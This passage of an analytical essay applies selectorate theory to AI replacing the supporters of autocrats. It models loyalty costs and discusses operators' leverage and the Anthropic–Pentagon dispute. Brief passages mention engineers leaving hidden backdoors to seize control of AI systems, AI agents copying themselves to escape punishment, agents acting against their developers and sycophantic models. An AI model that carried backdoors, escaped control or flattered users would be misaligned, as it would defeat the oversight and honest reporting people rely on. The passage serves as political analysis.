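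In a regime whose coalition is already a small fraction of the selectorate, supporters have almost as much to fear from exclusion as they ever could, so AI can add only a little. A leader gains far more from AI that his rivals do not have. The added fear would matter more in a broader regime. If AI cut the coalition from 5,000 to 500 in a selectorate of 10,000, for leader and rival alike, the cost of keeping supporters loyal would fall from 18.2% of revenue to 10.5%.

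### When exclusive command is worth less

The saving in the third case depends on when the rival gains control of the AI. If he gains it only after he has taken office and paid his backers, the leader pays about 1.0% of revenue, even less than before, because a defector then has a smaller chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. If the rival can seize the AI during the coup, he needs only a hundred people, and the leader's payments return to 10.1%. The AI therefore protects the leader only if it keeps obeying him while others try to take his office. Whether any leader could be sure of that depends on the people who run the system, whose power is the subject of the third view.

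A leader may also worry about who will control the AI next. The Forethought report notes that installing AI loyal to oneself sets a precedent for later leaders, and that a leader who cares enough about preventing future tyranny might prefer rules against it. This worry is more likely to restrain a president who expects to leave office alive than a dictator who does not.

The one-round version of selectorate theory, in which the rival chooses his lasting coalition before he pays anyone, does not show the value of exclusive command of AI. In that version the leader only has to match R/S, or $100,000, for each of his hundred supporters, so his bill is 1% of revenue whether or not the rival has AI. The value of exclusive command therefore depends on the disputed question of whether plotters get their money before the new ruler can discard them. If they do, a leader should care mainly about keeping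 AI from his rivals; otherwise, he gains nearly as much from AI that anyone can buy.

Exclusive command is also worth less if the rival can pay people unequally and spend almost the whole treasury on a single insider. In that case, the leader still needs spare supporters so that no single defection can bring him down.

Spare supporters also change how much shared AI is worth to the leader. Suppose he falls as soon as he has too few supporters, whether or not the rival has assembled a coalition. If he needs 1,000 people, he does best to keep about 3,330, at a cost of 20.4% of revenue. If AI reduces the number he needs to 100, he does best to keep about 1,050, as in the earlier example, at a cost of 12.2%. He saves about eight percentage points even if the rival has the same AI. Roughly half of the saving comes from supporters' greater fear of exclusion, because a defector's chance of a lasting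 place under the rival falls from about a third to about a tenth. The other half arises because the share of supporters who would have to desert at once to bring him down rises from about 70% to about 90%.

### Wealth from other sources

Surveillance could save a leader more than a smaller coalition would. In the case without AI, where each side has 1,000 supporters, the leader's bill would fall from 11.0% of revenue to 5.2% if automated surveillance detected half of all defectors before the rival could pay them and the leader only dismissed those he caught. This is more than six times the saving from the shared AI that cut both coalitions to a hundred, and it doesn't require replacing any generals with AI. Imprisoning or executing the people he caught would reduce the bill further. Surveillance, too, is an advantage that only the incumbent has.

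A leader can also grow richer because his country does. In the simple case, he keeps a fixed share of revenue, so an extra 1% of revenue is worth as much to him as shared AI that makes nine-tenths of his coalition unnecessary. His supporters also benefit, because a richer treasury lets the rival offer them more and the leader has to keep up.

The source of the new revenue may matter more than the amount. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Such a state needs educated and productive citizens less, and it can use the money to keep the army and other important groups loyal. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* offers a related hypothesis, that ordinary people had unusual leverage in industrial states because those states depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler who no longer depended on them could spend less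 on schools and hospitals. His coalition might not gain from this, because he could keep the savings himself.

Powerful supporters can also stop a leader from adopting policies that would make the country richer. According to an article in Fortune (2026) on economic liberalisation in autocracies, opening the economy can strengthen outsiders, such as a new business class, who may later force their way into the system and dilute the old guard's influence. A dictator who alienates a strong old guard risks a coup. If AI took over the old guard's work, he could open the economy anyway. The model leaves out this gain because it treats revenue as fixed, but the gain could easily be larger than what he saves on his supporters' pay.

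### The last indispensable person

When leader and rival both have AI, reducing the coalition further hardly lowers the cost of keeping supporters loyal. That cost is 10.0% of revenue with either ten essential supporters or one. If a single general could decide who ruled, the rival could offer him the whole treasury of $1 billion, and the leader would have to pay him $100 million a round to stay loyal. The cost falls to zero only when the leader needs nobody.

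The difference between a much smaller coalition and none is therefore important. In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the prospect of a ruler who replaces even his closest allies and then does entirely as he likes, which requires complete replacement. A ruler who has automated everything except the work of three or four people, and whose rivals could use the same machines, still pays those people a tenth of his revenue. This makes them extremely rich, and any of them may be able to ruin him. If he alone controlled the AI, he would avoid most of this expense, provided that his rival still had to share the treasury among a thousand backers.

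All these calculations assume that the leader's remaining supporters are certain to keep their places as long as he stays in power. Officers who have seen machines take over the work of nine hundred colleagues may doubt that.

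## The case that fear of one's own leader weakens loyalty

The loyalty norm depends on a difference in job security. A colonel who stays with the president expects to keep his post for as long as the president lasts, whereas one who helps a rival will probably lose his. Nobody can force the president to keep the colonel on, so the colonel needs some other reason to believe his post is secure.

In the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the colonel feels safe because the president has already chosen the people who suit him best, and a replacement would cost as much and be a worse fit. An AI stand-in undermines this reasoning because it can do the colonel's work without taking a share of the revenue. On the view that fear weakens loyalty, the colonel sees that the president now has a reason to drop him and becomes less willing to protect the president.

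Illness can have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) argue that when a leader's health fails, supporters doubt that he will be able to reward them in future, and some desert him. They may join a coup or simply not defend him against a crowd. Supporters also expect less from staying with a leader who has capable machines, because he may not want to keep his promises.

### When neither leader offers a safe place

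In the preprint *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) drops the assumption that the incumbent's coalition is fixed. She points out that Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein all purged people close to them, so insiders had good reason to fear the leader they already served. She compares two extreme cases. In the first, as in the original theory, insiders are sure of their places under the incumbent and unsure only of their places under the rival. In the second, they are equally unsure of their places under both. Their future is then worth the same whoever wins, so they compare only what each offers now. The rival will offer the whole revenue, so the incumbent must do the same and keeps nothing.

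Zeilberger illustrates this with an example from *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008). The country has 10,000 people, all of them in the selectorate, and a coalition of 300. Public goods make people more productive and so raise tax revenue. Her printed results do not satisfy her budget equation, apparently because she swapped the values for patience and the tax rate. In a recalculation with the values she lists, the leader of a secure coalition keeps about 19,400 of 83,100 units of revenue. If his supporters are equally unsure of him and the rival, revenue is 112,700 units and he keeps none of it. Each coalition member's private reward is about a third higher than in the secure coalition, and public goods are 85% higher.

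Zeilberger acknowledges that the rise in public goods is hard to reconcile with Stalin's or Amin's rule. She also expects real regimes to fall between her two cases, because supporters learn something about a leader from every year he spends in office. The second case is extreme because supporters would be as unsure of the incumbent as of the rival only if the incumbent drew a new coalition by lot from the whole selectorate in every round. With 100 supporters and a selectorate of 10,000, each supporter would have a 99% chance of losing his place each time. Officers worried about AI are likely to face a much smaller risk, and how much the leader must spend to keep their support depends on how small it is.

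### What a dismissal risk costs

The simple case with only private goods can be extended to include the dismissal risk, r. The formula and figures that follow are new arithmetic. Suppose that a supporter whom the leader drops gets nothing afterwards and that somebody else takes his place, so the coalition stays the same size. Let V be the value of a place in the coalition. A supporter who stays receives his pay, m/W, and has a 1 − r chance of still holding his place next round:

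V = m/W + δ(1 − r)V

If he defects, he receives his share of the whole treasury, R/W, and has a W/S chance of a lasting place with the rival. This is worth R/W + δ(W/S)V. The leader pays just enough to make the two options equal, which gives:

m = R(1 − δ(1 − r)) / (1 − δW/S)

When r is zero, this formula reduces to the earlier one. The table shows how much the leader must pay when δ is 0.9, revenue is $1 billion a round, and he has 100 supporters drawn from a selectorate of 10,000.

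| Dismissal risk per round | Share of revenue spent | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | $1,009,000 |
| 1% | 11.0% | $1,100,000 |
| 10% | 19.2% | $1,917,000 |
| 30% | 37.3% | $3,734,000 |
| 99% | 100% | $10,000,000 |

A dismissal risk (r) of 1% a round cancels what the president saved by cutting his coalition from 1,000 to 100 when his rival had the same AI. In a coalition of 100, that risk means supporters expect him to drop one of them each round. A 10% risk nearly doubles what he must pay his supporters. As in Zeilberger's second case, his rents disappear when a supporter's chance of keeping his place, 1 − r, is no better than his chance of a lasting place with the rival, W/S.

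The value of a place is about $10.1 million in every row of the table, because pay rises just enough to make up for the risk. The leader therefore bears the whole cost of his supporters' fear. A rival would use the same machines, but that does not help the leader, because the rival would also have to pay his supporters more for less secure places. Zeilberger infers that insiders may tolerate purges, or even stir up trouble in their own ranks, because insecurity raises their pay. But in this simple case the extra pay only compensates for the danger, so an insider comes out ahead only if he has private reasons to think himself safe, as the president's brother might.

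Dismissal can also mean more than losing an income. If it led to imprisonment, and a supporter considered imprisonment as bad as his place in the coalition was good, a 10% risk of dismissal would cost the leader 28% of revenue instead of 19%.

The formula fits AI in two situations. In one, AI lets the president give the colonel's post to a less experienced nephew. In the other, r is the chance that AI will soon let him do without his whole coalition. Supporters have good reason to fear the second, because a president whose rival has the same AI saves little until he can do without everyone. (A president with exclusive command of the AI also gains from partial replacement, but fear costs him only about a tenth of the amounts in the table.)

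### How quickly the fear fades

Bueno de Mesquita explained in his Harvard talk that supporters who survive a leader's reshuffles become less afraid of him. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) models this process and tests it with data from 165 countries. A new leader accepts help from whoever offers it, without knowing which supporters he will come to trust. He finds out slowly, because they try to please him and he assures each one that he likes them until he drops them. Fidel Castro appointed 21 cabinet ministers after his victory in 1959. Two were gone by the end of the year, and he replaced four more in 1960.

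In the model, the leader detects each supporter he would distrust with probability q per round, and replaces him. If α₀ (alpha) is the share of the coalition he can trust at the start, the trusted share after t rounds is:

α_t = α₀ / (α₀ + (1 − α₀)(1 − q)^t)

A supporter loses his place only if he is among the untrusted and the leader finds out, so the dismissal risk is:

r_t = q(1 − α_t)

As the leader removes people he distrusts, fewer of them remain, so the risk of removal falls towards zero and a place in the coalition becomes more valuable. The leader then cuts rewards, but not by enough to cancel the gain in loyalty, so he becomes safer while spending less. Leaders can lose power in this model, unlike in the 2002 one, because supporters sometimes become so dissatisfied with a leader's performance that his rewards cannot keep them loyal. Insecurity among supporters therefore makes a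 leader spend somewhat more and leaves him somewhat less safe.

The effect should be strongest in small coalitions, where most of what supporters stand to lose is private. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, argue that an autocrat gains his large advantage over rivals only once he can credibly promise his supporters future private goods. A new autocrat does not yet have that advantage. They contrast this early weakness with Saddam Hussein's position in 1990, after more than ten years in power. He invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings against him.

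AI monitoring could raise q by helping a leader find the coalition members he can't trust. Suppose he can trust half of his coalition at first. The next table compares a leader who detects 10% of the untrustworthy members each round with one who detects 50%. Each bill comes from putting that round's risk into the formula for m, with W/S at 0.01.

| Rounds completed | Dismissal risk, 10% detection | Dismissal risk, 50% detection | Bill, 10% detection | Bill, 50% detection |
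|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 14.6% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | under 0.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% |

Faster detection makes supporters much more afraid at first and much less afraid later. It does not save a new leader money overall. If he is as patient as his supporters, the extra pay that fear forces on him over his whole time in office is worth about 51% of one round's revenue with fast detection and 29% with slow detection. The total is higher with fast detection because he has to pay sooner. For a long-serving leader who already trusts 95% of his coalition, the same improvement in detection raises the risk only from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the risk falls quickly after that.

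Melnick and colleagues assume that the leader never mistakes a trustworthy supporter for an untrustworthy one. Monitoring software would make such mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of trusted supporters each round and the leader acted on its findings, their risk of dismissal would never fall much below 2%. He would then keep paying about 12% of revenue for his coalition, which is more than he paid for a coalition of a thousand supporters who felt safe.

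A very small coalition may also take longer to become secure. Valenzuela Correa and Smith assume that a leader who needs few people sets a higher standard for trusting them, so the share of the coalition he trusts at the start is W/S, the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's. With 10% detection, a new leader trusts half his coalition after 21 rounds if it is a tenth of the selectorate, and after 44 rounds if it is a hundredth. After 20 rounds, the larger coalition costs him 16.2% of revenue and the smaller one 18.5%, so the extra fear outweighs what he saves by having fewer supporters.

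A minister who keeps his post through ten reshuffles learns that the president trusts him, but a minister who survives automation only because no machine can yet do his work does not learn whether the president would keep him once a machine could. His risk of dismissal need not fall with the president's time in office, and it may rise each time the software improves. The life cycle model therefore does not support the claim that survivors of automation become more loyal, unless the president chose them for reasons that better software will not change.

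### The round in which people lose their places

A leader is in more danger while he is removing supporters than afterward. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, as in the 2002 one, a single defector can bring the leader down. If supporters knew exactly how he ranked them, those at the bottom would defect as soon as they suspected a purge. The leader therefore tells everyone that they rank high, and nobody has much reason to believe him. Supporters who don't know their rank still oppose a purge on average, because they would lose more by being dropped than they would gain by surviving it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a leader has to carry out a purge before anyone can react.

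In July 1979, six days after becoming president, Saddam Hussein called Iraq's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one at a time. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and 22 of the accused were later executed. The officials who remained cheered him vigorously once they realised they had survived.

Suppose the president will replace 900 of his 1,000 supporters with AI at the end of this round, and that any rival who took office would do the same. The supporters know about the plan but not which of them will be replaced, so each has a 90% chance of losing his place.

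| How supporters value money | Bill before the plan | Bill in the round of replacement | Bill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its amount | 11.0% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
| By its square root | 1.2% | 55.0% | 1.0% |

In the first row, a 90% risk of being replaced costs the president surprisingly little, because the hundred supporters who remain will hold posts worth about nine times as much as before. For supporters who value every dollar equally, the chance of keeping such a post makes up for most of the danger. If the president gave the other 900 posts to new people instead of machines, the remaining posts would not gain this value, and he would have to spend his entire revenue.

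The second row uses the square-root rule from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's examples, under which each extra dollar matters less the more a person already has. A small chance of great wealth then does little to make up for a large chance of losing everything, so the president has to spend more than half of his revenue to survive the round. This rule is probably closer to how most officers would feel. If the 900 knew their names were on the list, even his entire revenue would not keep them loyal under either rule.

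The president could proceed more slowly. If he replaced a fifth of his remaining supporters each round, he would have about 107 left after ten rounds. Under the square-root rule, his bill would be about 4% to 5% of revenue each round, which is far safer than 55% in a single round. Financially, then, piecemeal replacement is a good answer to the second view. But officers see it happening, and after several rounds of cuts they may not believe that he intends to stop at a hundred.

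A slow reduction could also leave a broader regime at a dangerous size for years. *Coups* (2025), another extension of selectorate theory, argues that one of the conditions that make a coup likely is a coalition close to the size at which its members receive the least. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, that size is 377. A president who started with several thousand supporters would have to pass through it, while one who started with a hundred would already be below it and moving away.

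Concealment helps only if the president hides the whole plan. If he hides only the names of the people he will dismiss, everyone is afraid, including those he means to keep. He might describe the new systems as advisers until the systems were ready, and then dismiss 900 people in a day. But it would be hard to develop and test machines that do officers' work without officers noticing, and those who noticed could act before the machines were ready.

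### Whether supporters can rely on his promises

A president could also promise pensions to the people he displaces. If supporters value money in proportion to its amount, pensions do not reduce the cost of insecurity, because he has to spend on pensions whatever he saves on pay. They help much more under the square-root rule. In the example of the 900, a pension of about half their former pay would hold the coalition together without any increase in pay during the round of replacement. The pensions would cost about 0.5% of revenue a round, far less than the 55%. But shrinking the coalition saves only 0.2% of revenue a round in that example, so the president would do better not to replace anyone unless the AI brought him some other benefit.

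Even an affordable pension is of little use if nobody expects the president to pay it. A retired colonel no longer commands troops, so he cannot punish the president for stopping the money. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) examines this problem for leaders who need captains to fight for them. A leader promises to reward his captains after victory, but once he has won he is tempted to keep the money. Myerson observes that if the leader could replace captains at no cost, he would have no incentive to pay any of them. The captains would know this beforehand, so nobody would fight for him.

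In one of Myerson's numerical examples, a ruler has revenue of 90 per unit of time and faces rivals who each have 30 captains. Paying his own captains as promised is worth at most about 109. Cheating them all and keeping the whole revenue until the next challenger defeats him is worth 360. He will therefore cheat if the only penalty is that his captains refuse to fight next time. He will pay only if they can remove him immediately, because cheating is then worth nothing. In this example, a ruler can raise an army of 30 if his captains can depose him, but a ruler who answers to nobody cannot raise any army.

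Myerson does not discuss AI, but it could make the problem worse. Under his figures, which include a 5% discount rate, a ruler whose machines could defeat every challenger would gain 1,800 by cheating, because he would receive the revenue forever. His captains could no longer deter him by refusing to fight. A pension would then depend on the serving officers' ability to overthrow him if he stopped paying it. They might want to, since they could expect the same treatment when they retired, but each round of automation would leave fewer of them able to do it.

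A defender of the first view could reply that frightened officers still have to act together, and that AI surveillance would make it risky to approach anyone. This is a serious objection to the claim that fear of dismissal leads to coups. It is weaker against the claim that fear leads to passive desertion, because an officer can decide alone to stand aside when a crowd marches on the palace.

Myerson also argues that a ruler weakens himself by keeping his supporters apart. If captains cannot talk to one another, he can cheat them one at a time, so each has less reason to trust him. In the model, such a ruler has to pay new captains in advance to win their confidence, and he can credibly maintain only a smaller force. This weakness matters as long as he needs people to take risks for him, but stops mattering if machines can do all of the fighting.

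Myerson's remedy is for the leader to give his supporters a court where they can meet, hear one another's complaints and turn on him together. A president with an army of machines would have to do more to make his promises believable. His officers would also need some way to stop the machines from protecting him, such as a share in the authority to command them or switch them off. He would then depend on whoever held that authority.

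## The case that dependence moves to those who run the AI

Even a president who gives his officers no authority over the AI systems has to share that authority with the people who keep the systems working. Someone has to train the AI, guard the passwords and repair the servers, and a head of state can't do any of this himself. On this view, a leader who replaces officers and officials with AI still has a coalition, but its members are now the operators. There may be fewer operators than there were officers, and they may be much harder to replace.

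### What operators could do to a leader

Operators can withhold the AI, alter it or hand it over to somebody else. What a particular operator can do depends on his job.

| Operators | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Engineers who train and instruct the models | Change whom the systems obey, or leave a hidden way to take control later |
| Security staff who hold passwords and encryption keys | Let a rival in, or lock the leader out |
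| Data-centre managers | Cut off computing power, or admit a rival's people to the building |
| Domestic AI companies | Refuse certain uses, stop supplying updates, or offer the same service to a rival |
| Foreign AI companies | Do the same from beyond the reach of the leader's police, perhaps on their own government's orders |

The people who run the AI can withhold it, much as an officer can refuse to fight, or alter it, as an official might quietly reinterpret his orders. They could also hand it to a rival, which could be worse for the leader than losing a general. An engineer who changes whom a robot army obeys brings the whole army, while a general who changes sides has to persuade his troops to come with him, and many of them may refuse.

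Operators therefore determine how much exclusive command of AI is worth. In the earlier example, exclusive command cut the cost of a hundred supporters from 10.1% of revenue to 1.1%. An operator who could hand the AI to a rival during a coup controls whether the ruler keeps that saving, which is about $90 million a round.

### The price of a small pool

Most armies have plenty of majors who could do a colonel's job, but far fewer people can keep a large AI system running, and fewer still know the particular system a government uses. A rival who took power would need the skills of those same few people. An operator who helped the rival would have a good chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, so the operator's exclusion risk is low and the loyalty norm is weak. A company that expects to supply whoever wins may stand aside even without a bribe.

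The survival condition gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the president's whole coalition is 100 operators, and only 200 people in the country could do their work. With the same patience as before (δ = 0.9), he has to spend 18.2% of revenue, or $1.8 million per operator. If he could choose from 10,000 people, he would spend 10.1%, or $1.0 million per operator. Before automation he spent 11.0% on a thousand officers, so with only 200 candidates he spends more in total on a coalition one-tenth the size.

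This calculation stretches the model a long way. Selectorate theory treats all members of a coalition as alike, but operators matter here because they differ from the rest. A more realistic coalition might have 50 operators from a pool of 100 and 50 generals and ministers from a pool of 9,900. If the rival splits the treasury equally among his backers, and the formula applies to each group separately, the leader pays an operator about 80% more than a general and spends 14.1% of revenue in total. But a rival who can pay unequally would offer most of the treasury to whichever operator could do the most damage.

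Not every operator can bring a leader down. A data-centre manager who shuts off the power for a day causes chaos, but does not replace the leader unless the machines were the leader's main protection.

Operators have little reason to fear dismissal, because the leader can hardly replace them. In the earlier figures, a hundred officers from a pool of 10,000 cost 19.2% of revenue if each saw a 10% risk of dismissal every round. A hundred operators who feel safe cost slightly less, even though their pool is only 200. A leader whose officers already expect machines to replace them may therefore lose nothing by depending on operators instead.

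### Power over what the ruler sees

An operator who controls what a ruler reads may not need to threaten him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI that sorts information and drafts decisions to the ministers and secretaries of imperial China. In Niu's account, the emperor kept the formal right to decide, but the practical capacity to govern passed to whoever handled his paperwork.

In 207 BC, near the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had told the truth, and from then on the officials feared him more than misleading the emperor.

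Tang emperors who found the civil service too slow used palace eunuchs to carry military orders. These messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so a report of famine could reach him too late to affect his decision to approve a campaign.

The Ming case is the closest parallel to a ruler automating his government to free himself from his ministers. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. He then had far more documents than one man could read, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could reject a draft, but then he had to work out the answer himself. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

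Niu finds the same points of control in modern AI. A search system selects a few documents out of thousands, and the user never sees the rest. A language model writes a fluent draft that the user can approve in a moment but would need hours to check. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach the models to agree with the user. A president who asks such a system whether his plan will work may get the answer he wants even if no courtier like Zhao Gao has arranged it.

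In that last case the president is misinformed, but he does not depend on anyone new. Power moves to another person only if someone with his own aims can adjust the software, and even that person may gain influence without a place in the winning coalition. Ming secretaries shaped many decisions, but they had no soldiers and emperors could dismiss them. Zhao Gao soon forced his emperor to commit suicide, and late Tang eunuchs, who commanded the palace army, chose emperors and murdered some of them. Control of the paperwork was most dangerous when the same people also controlled armed men. A state that used one AI system for both its briefings and its robot soldiers would recreate that combination.

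Niu's statistical analysis tests a narrower claim, that AI failures are less likely to become public where governments deliver more services online. It covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. A rise of 0.1 in a United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a public database would record any AI incident in that country the following year. This estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimate from a second model is, but that model uses only six countries and 48 observations. Among incidents that did become public, online services made no clear difference to the rate.

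Niu acknowledges that these data cannot show whether digital governments hide their failures or have fewer of them. The data also measure what the public learns in democracies, not whether a ruler loses authority to his staff. The case that a ruler does lose it rests on the Chinese history.

A ruler would also struggle to tell success from concealment. An operator who fixes every problem and one who hides every problem both send him good news. So he would take longer to learn which operators he could trust than which ministers, whose failures he may hear about from their enemies.

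### A supporter with nothing to lose

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states govern largely through threats and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which have no effect on software. The police cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing, and it may copy itself elsewhere before they can isolate it. It can also produce the words of a loyal Party member without any of the feelings that would make a person keep a promise.

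Veitch is writing about law, but his argument also applies to private goods. An AI stand-in has no salary, villa or family to protect. It loses nothing if a rival excludes it or its current leader dismisses it, so the loyalty norm cannot keep it loyal.

If the machine wants nothing, as Veitch says, a rival cannot bribe it. MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept this and still expect the machine to make a dictator more secure, because what it does depends on how its developers trained it and who can change it afterwards. A ruler who can have the machine retrained or deleted does not need to punish it. But he needs people who can retrain or delete it for him, and a rival can bribe or frighten them as easily as he could any general.

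Veitch expects that no regime will be able to predict how autonomous systems develop, align them with its values or punish them. He argues from law and philosophy rather than from tests of actual systems, though some AI agents have already acted against their developers' wishes. If Veitch is right, a ruler who relies on such systems would be worse off than one who depends on their operators, because a ruler could at least negotiate with an engineer who held his army hostage.

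Veitch also points out that when AI replaces workers, an authoritarian state has more unemployed and angry citizens. Its ruler might then need reliable enforcers more than before, but he would already have handed their work to machines that he could neither reward nor threaten.

### When a company refused its government

A 2026 dispute in the United States gives some idea of how much leverage an AI company has over a government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with the US military since 2024. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day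 before.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It added that, to the company's knowledge, these two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

The government responded by replacing its supplier. The president announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 6 March his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic said in a statement that month that the Pentagon had announced a deal with OpenAI, a competitor.

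Both sides said that soldiers should run military operations. Anthropic said no private company should take part in operational decisions, and described its exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. According to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general said that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control did not belong to "a tech company".

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a separate designation under another law. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the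 case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration has asked it not to.

For a leader who relies on operators, the most useful part of the case is the dispute over what Anthropic could still do after delivering its model. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the court in a filing that it could not see the deployed model, had no technical means of controlling it and had no "kill switch". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the ruling, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

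According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depended on what the company did, regardless of its motives. A nervous ruler would reason similarly, since an operator who can alter the AI is a danger to him whatever the operator now intends.

The dispute is weak evidence that operators join the winning coalition. Anthropic could refuse to extend its terms, but it could not remove the president, and he had another supplier. It also refused openly, as Nixon's attorney general did, whereas an operator who wanted to help a rival would keep his plans secret. An autocrat's supplier would have no independent court to appeal to and might refuse less often.

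Nevertheless, the department allowed itself up to six months to remove Anthropic's products, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that it kept using the company's government model after the designation. A procurement office may be able to tolerate a six-month delay, but a coup can be over in a day. A leader with several possible replacements for an operator can therefore still depend on that operator during a coup.

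The political effects could be larger if AI became much more capable. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision. They warn that it could produce a despotic state with vastly better surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost legitimacy to private groups with their own AI. A ruler who fears the second outcome has a reason to take control of AI companies early.

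### What it would cost to keep operators in check

A state that owns its models escapes a company's terms of use and can order its own staff to do what a contractor might refuse. Anthropic's account of its deployed model suggests that a government may get part of this protection just by holding a copy on its own machines. But the copy contains whatever its makers trained into it, and it falls behind as newer models appear. To keep up, the state has to pay for its own research, chips and data centres. It also needs the same scarce engineers that companies do, and they may emigrate if they dislike their new employer. Ownership therefore moves the leader's dependence from a company to his own employees. He can arrest them, but if only a few understand the system, arresting one of them damages it.

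The ruler could train more specialists. In the example of 100 operators, raising the number of qualified people from 200 to 1,000 would cut the bill from 18.2% of revenue to 11.0% and save $72 million a round. He would gain if training and retaining each of the 800 extra specialists cost less than about $90,000 a round. But letting the reserves work on the real system would increase the number of people who could hand it to a rival, and without that access they may need months to learn it. A second AI system from another supplier would help in an emergency, but he would have to pay for both systems and make sure that no one person could take over both.

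Dividing authority among operators saves the leader more money but reduces flexibility. Suppose five operators, drawn from a pool of ten people who could do the job, can change whom the AI obeys. If any one of them can do it alone, a rival can offer that person the whole treasury, so the leader has to pay each of the five $182 million a round, or 91% of his revenue in total. If all five have to agree, the rival has to split the treasury among them, and the leader's total payment falls to 18.2% of revenue.

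The same rule gives each of the five a veto over the leader, so he can't change the system's instructions in a crisis if any one of the five refuses or can't be reached. He might try to stop them from conspiring by keeping them apart, but then they would have the same reason to distrust him that Myerson's isolated captains have to distrust their leader.

Surveillance looks like the best value for money. If it worked as well as in the earlier example and caught half of all defectors, it would cut the cost of the 100 operators from 18.2% of revenue to 6.5%. But the operators also run the surveillance, and whoever maintains it is well placed to exempt himself. A leader who cannot judge technical work needs other experts to inspect it, and he has to keep those inspectors loyal too.

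The safeguards Niu proposes would help the ruler check what he is told. They include a record of the documents the AI left out, a compulsory delay before important approvals, independent evaluators and a written case against each recommendation. Niu concedes that they all slow the government down. A ruler who adopted AI because his ministers were slow would lose some of the speed he had gained.

Finally, AI could do the operators' work as well. This would reduce their number, but the leader might not spend less on them in total. If one operator remains and only one other person could replace him, keeping him loyal still costs $182 million a round. To do without him, the leader would have to instruct the system himself and confirm that it had followed his instructions. If he can't read its code, he has to rely on another AI system to check it, and therefore on the people who trained that second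 system. They may have left his service years ago, in which case their power over him depends on whether they left themselves a way to regain access to it.

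## Whether replaceable supporters are in fact loyal and cheap

Colonels and engineers may not weigh their future places in the coalition as carefully as selectorate theory assumes. They might act out of habit, faith or terror, or think no further ahead than this year's pay. If so, AI could greatly change their prospects without changing their behavior.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, write the comparison in a form that makes clear what a test has to measure. Let γ_I (gamma) be a supporter's chance of keeping his place under the incumbent, and γ_C his chance of a lasting place under the challenger. The incumbent's advantage is:

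δ(γ_I − γ_C)(V − U)

V is the value of what coalition members will receive in the long run, and U is the same value for everyone else. Since γ_I is one minus the dismissal risk and γ_C is one minus the exclusion risk, the first bracket equals the exclusion risk minus the dismissal risk. A supporter with a 99% exclusion risk and a 10% dismissal risk should therefore be as loyal as one with an 89% exclusion risk and no dismissal risk, if their places are worth the same. To separate the effects of the two risks, researchers need a factor that changes only one of them. A leader's health and time in office mainly affect γ_I, while the size of the selectorate mainly affects γ_C.

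### Pay over a leader's time in office

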